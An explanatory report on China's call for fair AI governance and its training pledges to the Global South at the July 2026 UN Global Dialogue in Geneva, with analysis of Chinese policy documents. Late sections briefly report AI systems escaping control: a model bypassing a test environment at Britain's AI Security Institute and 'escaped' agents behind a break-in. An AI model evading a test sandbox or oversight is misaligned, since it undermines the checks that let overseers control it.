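# China's call for fair AI governance and its training pledge to the Global South at the UN's Geneva Dialogue, July 2026

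## What is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly forum where all UN member states, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. There, China called for fair, inclusive and shared governance of AI and offered to help developing countries build AI skills, partly through training programmes.

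The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and China counts itself among them. At the UN these countries negotiate mainly through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc named after the 77 states that founded it in 1964. The bloc now has many more members, and China aligns itself with it. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build, use and govern AI and those that cannot.

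Capacity-building is help, such as training, equipment, money, data or institutions, that lets a country do something for itself. The term can cover anything from a two-week course for civil servants to a national data centre, so a promise of "capacity-building" means little until the government making it specifies what help it will provide.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

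The Dialogue goes back to September 2024, when UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital policy that is part of the wider Pact for the Future. Governments committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and to helping developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems. They also encouraged partnerships that would provide training, open models, open data and compute.

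The UN General Assembly set out the details eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. It adopted the resolution by consensus, though blocs wanted different things from it. According to the UN's press account, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that this should not be taken as a compromise on its core priorities, notably capacity-building and meaningful participation in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the independence of the scientific panel and the role of participants from outside government.

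The job that the Assembly gave the Dialogue is a modest one. Governments and others meet there to discuss international cooperation and to share best practices and lessons learned. The aim is to put AI to work for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries. The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
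- capacity gaps, including skills in high-performance computing in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The mandate does not cover military AI. The resolution has no procedure for adopting binding rules, spending money, or registering and checking governments' pledges. The secretariat has to manage "within existing resources", and travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. A government that offers training at the Dialogue therefore does so on its own behalf, and the resolution does not require it to report what it delivered.

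### How the Geneva session worked

Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the session. The rules require one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. Four UN bodies shared the secretariat: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies; UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture; the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; and the Secretary-General's executive office.

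Six months of consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. ITU did not break the governments down by region or income, so it is hard to tell how far rich countries shared this preference. Still, China's training pledge was in the area that governments as a group had ranked first.

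The organisers grouped the seven subjects into four themes, which Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* matches to the paragraphs of the resolution. The theme of bridging AI divides is the closest to China's offer and combines capacity-building with open-source software and open models. The other three themes were AI's opportunities and implications; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights.

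Speeches filled the first morning. After the opening ceremony, the scientific panel had an hour, heads of delegation had two, and a plenary of governments and other participants had one. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the afternoon sessions on AI's implications and on bridging AI divides starting at the same time.

Countries spoke in the order of a speakers' list, which they did not finish on the first day. In the UN's transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the co-chairs resume the list with Germany's digital minister. Delegates who wanted to speak in the thematic sessions also had to sign up in advance. The UN described those sessions as a source of practical ideas and possible priority actions for the co-chairs to consider in their summary. The format leaves room for many prepared statements but rather little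 argument between speakers.

Attendance figures vary by source. The United Nations reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. Tammsaar welcomed "nearly 4,000" people at the opening session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a total of over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together. All 193 member states were invited, but by the UN's own count about thirty did not send a delegation.

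### The outcome, and the next session

The formal result of the two days is a non-binding summary that the co-chairs wrote afterwards. As Global Partners Digital points out, the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. A government that dislikes a sentence in it can reply that it never agreed to it.

The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the abstract in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office:

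- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Lasting divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

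Few governments would object to any of this, and "convergence" is the co-chairs' own assessment. The point about capacity is the most useful one for judging a training offer. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes capacity as a move beyond access, towards the ability to develop, shape and govern AI. A course that teaches people to operate a finished product would do little to build that ability.

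The Dialogue meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces the appointment in October 2026 of its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because governments must, for the first time in this process, reach shared conclusions about priorities. Resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result feeds into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

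At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution provides for annual meetings but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed discussion among policy specialists in July 2026. Participants noted that the scientific panel's mandate runs for three years, while the Dialogue's covers only one more meeting. A multi-year training pledge made at the Dialogue could therefore outlast it.

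### What the Scientific Panel found about concentration

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or Scientific Panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. No nationality may have more than two seats, and China and the United States have two each. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. The members report evidence but make no policy recommendations. They released a first assessment on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one should follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

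That first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), gives figures on the concentration of AI, which developing countries often complain about. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. In the same year, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models, so firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and access.

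Neither count is exact. The compute figure leaves out clusters unknown to outsiders, and the model count depends on someone's judgment of which models are "notable". Better data might well shift the balance between the United States and China, but it is much less likely to change the position of the other 190 or so countries.

China's place in these figures is awkward for a country that speaks as part of the Global South. It looks behind in computing power, with a fifth as much as the United States, but it produced about a third of the year's notable models, nearly three times as many as all the countries outside the top two combined. To a government in Africa or the Pacific, China is one of the two main sources of AI models.

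Further up the supply chain, single companies dominate some steps. The Panel lists ASML in Europe, which makes the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns; TSMC in East Asia, which manufactures the most advanced chips; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs AI chips. Each works at a step where one provider has at least 80% of the world market. In high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and the sale of online access to large AI models, the three biggest providers reportedly hold over 60%. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are all based outside mainland China, so Beijing shares some of poorer countries' dependence on foreign suppliers for advanced chips.

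Drawing on UN Trade and Development, the Panel reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to follow how fast the technology is changing.

The Panel's central claim is that access is only part of the AI divide. A country can have good access to foreign models and cloud services and still have little practical control over their standards, their safeguards or how well they fit local needs. The Panel's preliminary report distinguishes three linked kinds of capacity: infrastructure, talent, and the ability to govern AI and use it in public services. A country without computing or testing facilities of its own risks losing its skilled people, which is a problem for any programme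 that supplies only training.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a partial workaround for the infrastructure problem. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the producer cannot withdraw access later. They also pose a safety risk, because users can weaken or remove the safeguards and the producer cannot see or stop misuse.

Developing countries have little money for AI. Guterres told the opening session that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity a "rounding error" by comparison. He also said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Training is scarce even within the UN's own programmes. On the second day, a UNESCO official presented a count of 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities, according to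 the UN transcript. The count included about 500 AI tools and about 500 research products, but only 152 training and outcome reporting items combined.

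## What did China say and promise in Geneva?

Three officials spoke for China in Geneva: Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, who led the delegation; Jia Guide, the ambassador to the UN in Geneva; and Shen Jian, Jia's deputy. They stated many principles and made several general offers of help, but none is on record as giving a target that an outsider could check. The one figure linked to China's offer is 200 training programmes on the digital economy and AI over five years. China Daily reported the figure, but its origin is unclear.

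The United Nations published transcripts of the speeches made with speech-recognition software and warned that they are not official documents. One misnames Li as "Li Shengli". Some of the English is probably an interpreter's, so the order and substance of the points are more reliable than the exact words. Readers can check the transcript of Li's speech against Chinese reports, and Jia's against a short summary from the foreign ministry.

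### Li Lecheng's three proposals

Li spoke in the government plenary on the morning of 6 July, between the ministers of Spain and Cambodia. Ministers had three minutes each, and the organisers switched off the microphone when the time ran out. That left little time for details such as budgets or timetables.

Li's first proposal was "AI for all", the principle that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. Li said China would help other countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI capabilities through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of states that China co-chairs with Zambia. Li also mentioned "concrete projects" in South-South cooperation (among developing countries) and triangular cooperation (where a richer country or an international body joins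 in). Li did not say which countries would get help, how much they would get, or when.

The second proposal was cooperation on open-source AI, which Li called "a shared asset for all humanity". Li said Chinese models had made AI much cheaper to adopt and named two of them, DeepSeek and one that appears in the transcript as "Kwang", most likely Alibaba's Qwen. This proposal has an advantage over the others because the models already exist, and a university in Nairobi or Dhaka can download them without waiting for a Chinese ministry to organise anything. But companies release these models, and Li did not promise that they would continue to, saying only that China was committed to promoting open-source AI for industry, academia and research institutions.

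The third proposal, jointly built global governance, consisted almost entirely of principles. Li called for a balance between development and safety, ethics reviews of technology, and frameworks and standards based on broad international consensus. The only dated item in the speech was an invitation to the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July.

*李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), a Chinese report from the following day, supports this outline and gives the same three proposals. It appeared in China Electronics News (中国电子报), a trade newspaper that Li's own ministry supervises. The report places the speech in the opening ceremony, whereas the transcript shows Li speaking later in the morning. The Chinese heading of the first proposal is closer to "fair and inclusive development", while the English heading, "AI for all", omits the word "fair".

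Another difference may matter more. In the English transcript, Li offers to help countries develop AI "capabilities". The paper's longer report a week later, 中国电子报's *李乐成率团出席联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议等系列活动* (2026), describes China helping them develop AI "technologies and services". A country keeps the capabilities it acquires, but a foreign company may go on supplying a service. The Chinese wording leaves more room for continued foreign supply, though it does not exclude helping countries build capabilities of their own.

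Li spoke again on 7 July at a seminar of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, which is separate from the capacity-building group. *中国智慧促进人工智能向善普惠发展* (王, 马 and 陈, 2026), an overview for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Li presented China's achievements in AI and called for stronger international cooperation. Jia told the same seminar that China would work with all sides to steer AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. As reported, neither remark added to the offer of training.

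王 and colleagues also wrote that China's approach won wide approval among delegates, but their evidence is rather thin. They quoted an official of a telecoms industry group and staff of two UN bodies, who praised China's open models, industrial AI and support for multilateralism. They quoted no one from a government that might send people to a Chinese training course.

### Jia Guide's definition of digital sovereignty

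Jia spoke late in the afternoon of 6 July, in the session on bridging AI divides. The transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* has Jia making three suggestions:

- Countries should narrow the gaps in AI development and "abandon the mindset of technological hegemony and barriers".
- They should promote innovation while guarding "the red line of security".
- They should build digital infrastructure that works across borders, coordinate their policies and "oppose drawing ideological lines".

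These are all principles. Jia didn't name a country, but the complaint about barriers fits the United States, whose export controls limit who can buy advanced AI chips.

The most distinctive part of the speech was Jia's definition of digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". By this definition, a government is sovereign if it can buy or download a Chinese system, an American one or both without being punished for it. This addresses a real worry among smaller states that using one great power's technology will cause them to lose access to the other's. The definition is also convenient for China, which has AI products to offer. That same week, Chinese companies were showing household robots and a video-generation model at the AI for Good summit in Geneva.

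Other speakers in the session meant something more demanding by digital sovereignty. Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, described it as "a continuous process of reducing dependencies". He meant that a state should strengthen its own abilities in the most critical layers of infrastructure, spread its purchases among several suppliers and develop local alternatives where it can. He did not mean that it should produce everything at home, which perhaps two countries could do. Senegal's digital minister, who co-chaired the session, said in closing that participants understood the term differently, and that "for us, it's about upskilling".

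These definitions give different answers for a country that imports all its AI systems but chooses its suppliers freely. By Jia's definition, the country already has digital sovereignty. By Garcia's, it still has most of the work to do, and by the Senegalese minister's, the answer depends on whether its own people can understand and run the systems. Training matters a great deal under the minister's definition and hardly at all under Jia's, so it is a little odd that China chose Jia's definition while offering training.

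Jia finished by listing what China had already done: its governance initiative and capacity-building plan, its part in the first General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, the group it set up with Zambia, and a series of workshops. Jia gave no figures for the workshops and announced no new ones. Like Li, Jia invited everyone to Shanghai.

The official English summary of the speech, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), is much shorter, at two paragraphs. It keeps the definition of digital sovereignty almost word for word but omits the lines about technological hegemony and ideological divisions. The ministry may have wanted a milder text for foreign readers, or it may have cut those lines for length.

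### Shen Jian and the Global Network of Centers

China made the first of its statements on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, at a ceremony for the new Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The network is a voluntary, UN-backed association of universities, AI laboratories and research centres. Its members share resources, including courses, as Garcia explained in the session on AI divides. Two Brazilian institutions have joined.

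Membership figures for the network differ. Guterres told the opening session that more than 20 member states had responded to an invitation to nominate centres, according to the United Nations transcript. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* reports that representatives of 19 "countries and organizations" from four continents signed the cooperation framework at the launch. Both figures could be right, because a state can nominate a centre before anyone signs for it. Since the 19 include organisations, the number of countries that signed could be well below 20.

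According to the same account, the network took nearly two years to prepare. Work therefore began around the autumn of 2024, when governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, and well before the General Assembly wrote the rules for the Dialogue. China therefore did not devise the network for the Geneva meeting.

The network plans to develop AI training programmes, promote open computing infrastructure and help members share knowledge. A group of universities can share courses fairly cheaply with little central funding, but computing infrastructure costs more and needs more central funding. Neither Guterres nor the Shanghai government mentioned a budget for the network, an amount of compute or a number of trainees. Guterres spoke of the proposed Global Fund for AI, which is meant to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, as a separate project.

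China takes part in the network through the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, a founding member directed by Fudan's president, Jin Li. The Shanghai Municipal Government says the centre helped coordinate the network's creation. It also says the centre organised training modules over the past year for officials and researchers from the Global South, covering AI ethics, security governance and the mechanisms of international cooperation. Such courses could help a ministry write rules or take part in negotiations, but they would not meet the separate need for engineers who can train models.

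In Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), Shen welcomes the network, calls for "more concrete and sustainable cooperation" on training and on the use of the technology, and says China is ready to help the network expand its partnerships. The offer was general, and Shen did not name a Chinese contribution beyond Fudan's membership. At least some follow-up came quickly. Several member institutions took part in a forum in Shanghai on 17 July that included a roundtable on the network, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026).

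### Where the figure of 200 programmes comes from

China Daily reported a figure of 200 programmes in five years. This is the only part of the Chinese offer that comes close to a countable commitment, because it has both a number and a time frame. The evidence suggests that Li did not announce it from the podium on 6 July.

The transcript of Li's speech does not mention 200 training programmes. It was produced by a speech-recognition program that turned Li Lecheng into Li Shengli. The program could have garbled a figure too, but it is less likely to have dropped a whole sentence and left the rest of the passage reading smoothly. The 7 July report in 中国电子报, a ministry's trade paper, covers the same three proposals but also omits the figure, which the paper would have had good reason to print. The figure is also missing from the transcript of Jia's speech, the foreign ministry's summary of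 that speech, and Xinhua's report on Shen.

The figure of 200 programmes may have come from a written statement, which delegations could also submit and which could hold more than a three-minute speech. An official may have given it on the sidelines. Or the newspaper may have included an earlier promise in its report on Geneva, possibly one that Premier Li Qiang made in September 2025. If the 200 programmes date from then, China promised no additional training in Geneva, and part of the five years had already passed when the Dialogue opened.

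Until an official text settles whether China pledged the 200 programmes at the Dialogue, it is safer to say only that the press linked the pledge to that meeting. Governments often repeat old commitments at new meetings, and doing so need not imply bad faith. A repeated promise can still be worth having, but it should not count as a new one.

China pledged 200 programmes, but a programme can be a short online seminar or a year of study. The 200 also cover both AI and the digital economy, so some could be e-commerce courses with little AI in them. Anyone who wants to check the pledge in five years will need a list of courses, the number of people on each, and a start date.

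Some other speakers in Geneva were more precise than China. Kenya's digital economy minister said the country aimed to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 with a new course from UNESCO and Oxford. UNESCO's director-general said the agency would train more than a million teachers by 2028 with the Varkey Foundation, an education charity. But Kenya was training its own officials, and China is more fairly compared with other governments that offer help abroad. China was not unusual among them. Japan's representative spoke of training engineers, policymakers and teachers in Southeast Asia and Africa, and Australia's described programmes in the Pacific and Southeast Asia, but neither gave a target.

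### A Chinese scientist presents for the Scientific Panel

Another Chinese speaker, Song Haitao, presented the findings of the Scientific Panel's seventh working group on 6 July, shortly before Li spoke. Song spoke as a member of the Panel, not for the government. Guterres had stressed that morning that Panel members serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, any company, any institution".

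Song spoke about how to build a reliable framework for governing AI, and much of the talk was about measurement. Policymakers have to make decisions based on weak evidence because measurement methods cannot keep up with the technology. Existing measures focus on money, computing power and what AI systems can do. Song wanted researchers to look also at institutions, the training of talent, and the actual effects of AI. The working group itself could hardly measure what governance achieves in practice, for a company or for a country, and it lacked evidence from the Global South.

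China came up once, when Song offered it as a counterexample after saying that most countries, especially in the Global South, have no part in making standards. Song said that China, through its systematic cooperation with the UN, "has been able to empower developing countries", but gave no data for this. The obstacles Song described also make the claim hard to support, because it would need evidence from the Global South about what governance achieves.

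Song also praised open-source AI as an opportunity for developing countries and an expression of UN values, while acknowledging that it does not solve everything. This emphasis was close to that of Li's second proposal, though many researchers outside China are also enthusiastic about open models. In the transcript, Song does not mention the safety risk that the Panel's preliminary report attributes to open-weight models, but a few minutes of interpreted speech left little room for qualifications.

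The Chinese newspaper 中国电子报 put it more strongly, reporting that Chinese scientists on the Panel spoke at the Dialogue and systematically publicised China's achievements in AI, its experience of governance and its international contributions. That does not describe Song's presentation well, since only one sentence of it was about these subjects. The paper did not name the scientists or the sessions, so it may have been referring to another appearance, perhaps by the Panel's second Chinese member. It may also have exaggerated for readers in China.

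A newspaper under the industry ministry presented the scientists' work as publicity for China, which is hard to reconcile with the independence Guterres had described. That portrayal came from the newspaper, so it would be unfair to judge Song's independence by it. But the Panel's evidence is supposed to persuade governments that distrust both the United States and China, and reports like this one make that harder.

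## What does China mean by fair and inclusive AI governance?

Chinese officials mostly use "fair" to mean fair between countries. A month before Geneva, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China wanted an open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, as Zhao reported in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026). In this sense, a country faces discrimination when it cannot buy chips or has no say in the rules. Chinese documents cover discrimination against individuals more briefly, such as when a biased algorithm turns someone down for a loan.

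China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published three documents that set out the country's position. Xi Jinping launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to IBTimes. The 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out of that year's World AI Conference. Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, Chinese diplomats submitted *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) to a UN meeting on cyber security in New York. None of these documents is binding, even on China, and much of the wording is vague, so it helps to ask what each claim would require or forbid if governments followed it.

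### An equal right to develop AI

Li Lecheng's principle of "AI for all" goes back to the Initiative, in which China called for states to have the same right to build and use AI whatever their size, power or "social system". In diplomatic language, "social system" means a country's political and economic order. Under this principle, a government could not cite communist party rule as a reason to refuse to sell chips to China. China also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

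Taken literally, this would forbid the American export controls on advanced AI chips, which Washington tightened the same week Xi launched the Initiative. It would also forbid allies from agreeing to withhold chipmaking machines from a rival. A rule that treated every buyer alike, such as a worldwide ban on selling AI tools for designing bioweapons, would probably be allowed.

Chinese writers have made the link to export controls explicit. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, 青原 (2026) accused certain countries of repeatedly imposing unilateral controls and splitting the AI supply chain, and blamed the resulting distrust for holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was milder in *China's vision for global AI governance*, accepting that every country has legitimate security concerns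 and listing data localisation (making firms keep data inside the country) alongside chip controls as a barrier. China has its own data localisation rules and requires export licences for some metals that chipmakers need, so the principle would constrain Beijing too.

An equal right of this kind protects a country from interference but doesn't entitle it to help. A guarantee that nobody will block chip orders does little for a country whose main problem is an unreliable power supply. China uses softer language about help, and in the Action Plan it only "encourages" leading AI countries to build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories and run training.

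China also says less about its own monopolies. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, told the Geneva meeting that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. For these groups, removing American barriers to Chinese companies would not by itself make the system fair.

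### The UN as the "main channel"

In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating an international institution for AI. By 2025 it wanted governments to "take the U.N. as the main channel", and it backed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by name. Jia Guide repeated the phrase "main channel" in Geneva.

Making the UN the main channel would move decisions from smaller groups such as the G7, whose members are rich democracies, to the General Assembly. Every state has one vote there, none has a veto, and developing countries are the majority. China wrote in its position paper that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance and that no country should impose rules on others. The G7 could still agree on standards for its own members, but it could not expect other countries to adopt them as a condition of trade.

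China gives the UN the "main" role in AI governance, but not the only one. 青原 listed the UN alongside the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body China proposed, and conceded that the UN struggles to coordinate AI governance worldwide. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, described the UN as a core that works with bodies such as the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. China has not spelled out what separates a legitimate regional body from a "small circle". Presumably a body counts as legitimate if it includes developing countries, but that leaves Beijing much room to approve of the groups it belongs to.

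China also wants governments to have the "leading role" in AI governance, with others taking part, and it wrote in the position paper that private-sector governance should not replace state governance. This would leave AI companies less free to decide on their own which countries may use their models, or what counts as safe enough to release. Many governments outside China would sympathise with that aim. A leading role for states would also give less weight to the engineers, academics and campaigners who have helped run internet governance for decades.

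### The right to choose AI products

China has promoted "cyber sovereignty", a state's authority over the internet within its borders, since at least December 2015, when it made this one of its four principles for governing the internet, according to China Daily. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the foreign ministry presented digital sovereignty as the next step. It said countries have the right to choose their own path of AI development and their own "AI technologies, products, and services", and that "No country should be forced to take sides." Jia's earlier definition of digital sovereignty, given in Geneva, covered only products.

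Under this rule, a chip supplier could not require buyers to remove Chinese models from their data centres as a condition of sale, and a government could not threaten a neighbour with sanctions for buying Chinese equipment. The rule would also bar Beijing from punishing a country that chose an American supplier.

China's position is less clear when a government bans a Chinese model from its ministries on security grounds. The ban is an exercise of digital sovereignty under the right to choose. But China also asks countries to avoid "over-securitization", by which it means treating ordinary trade and technology as a security threat, and to provide a "non-discriminatory development environment". A Chinese diplomat could use those phrases to object to the ban. The right to choose therefore protects a country's decision to adopt a Chinese product more firmly than its decision to reject one.

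Chinese officials also raise security concerns about foreign AI. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chen may well be right, but if China can judge for itself which foreign systems threaten it, so can India or Kenya. The position paper offers no test for telling a real threat from an exaggerated one.

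### Open sharing of models and know-how

In 2023 China proposed sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available to the public "under open-source terms". The more detailed and more careful Action Plan of 2025 covers cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation, safety guidelines and the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". China did not define "non-sensitive", so each government could presumably decide what to hold back. A government plan of 17 July 2026 also promotes open-source development, along with better access to data and computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

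Chinese companies have done more here than the documents would require. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, lists three recent models with downloadable weights: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Users who follow the licence terms pay no licence fee, and online access costs much less than for comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth as much. Companies outside China also release open-weight models, as Meta did in August 2026.

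Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits each, so running it requires a group of high-end chips. A country can also learn little from the weights about how a company collected its data or trained the model. It would need that know-how to build its own model, and none of the three documents requires a company to share it.

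### Balancing development and safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so English versions of the same policy can seem to be about accidents or national defence. In the Initiative, China asked countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", to test AI systems according to their level of risk, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the Action Plan, it also called for sharing information about threats and preparing emergency responses. By 2026 it wanted global standards for testing the risks of large models.

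This would require governments to test systems and agree on how. It would also be a reason against safety measures that slow one country's AI more than another's, and probably against a general pause. When Anthropic called for slower AI development, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic. Equal emphasis gives no guidance on what to do when safety and development conflict, as they do over open-weight models.

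The evidence on those models is mixed. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an open Chinese model to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, after more restricted American models proved less useful. The newspaper also reports that Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. 青原 wrote that criminals had used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, and that a single flaw in a widely used open model had harmed companies in dozens of countries. The essay still recommends openness, particularly for tools that detect risks and deepfakes. Starting with those tools is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a company should publish the weights of its most capable model.

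### How official warnings about loss of control grew

Well before the Geneva meeting, Chinese officials were preparing for the risk that AI could escape human control. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator included the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which act more independently than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

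On 24 June 2026, twelve days before the Global Dialogue opened, Premier Li Qiang told a business audience in Dalian that the risks of "technological runaway and ethical lapses" had become more pronounced, according to Xinhua's *China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026). He warned that the consequences could be severe if governance failed to keep pace. In Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", nearly the same wording as in the 2023 Initiative.

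A third version of the safety framework followed in September. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026) that this version explicitly covers loss of control and malicious use.

The starkest language came in the Qiushi essay of 16 November. 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that the result could threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may see the passage as the journal's own view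 rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The essay's remedies are a better guide to policy than that one sentence. 青原 proposed warning systems, emergency plans and firm red lines, but wanted international cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust for harder talks later. Miailhe argued for nearly the opposite order. He wanted China and the United States to agree first on limits for loss of control and malicious use, starting with ways to monitor and respond to incidents. The Qiushi approach is easier to carry out when governments distrust each other. But if frontier models already show signs of escaping control, spending several years on less sensitive subjects may delay work on the main danger.

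### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The table compares the three documents on the points where they differ most.

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Position paper, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Talks within the UN on a new AI institution | UN as "main channel"; support for the Panel and Dialogue | Multilateral rules; no "small-circle governance" |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers must respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | Respect for national sovereignty as a general principle | Countries may choose their AI products without taking sides |
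| Open source | AI available "under open-source terms" | Open-source communities, with limits for sensitive technology | Not mentioned |
| Help for developing countries | Assistance in general terms | Infrastructure, laboratories, training and datasets | One sentence on capacity-building |
| Individuals | Privacy; no bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Privacy; less bias; attention to women and children | Neither privacy nor bias mentioned |

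Xiao describes the Initiative as the normative foundation and the Action Plan as a move towards practical cooperation. That is a fair description of the first two years, since the Action Plan has much more than the Initiative about infrastructure, data and training, and less about ideological lines and coercion.

China's treatment of sovereignty changed the most. In 2023, sovereignty mainly meant that suppliers had to obey local law and stay out of other countries' internal affairs. By 2026, when China had more AI products to sell, it meant that buyers had a right to choose products without outside pressure.

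Some of the other differences may come from the setting. China wrote the position paper for a UN forum on cyber security, so the absence of open source doesn't mean that Beijing has dropped it, especially since a government plan had promoted it the week before. The same caution applies to privacy and bias. However, the paper does cover fair competition, supply chains and the choice of AI products, which aren't narrow cyber security issues either.

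### Fairness to individuals

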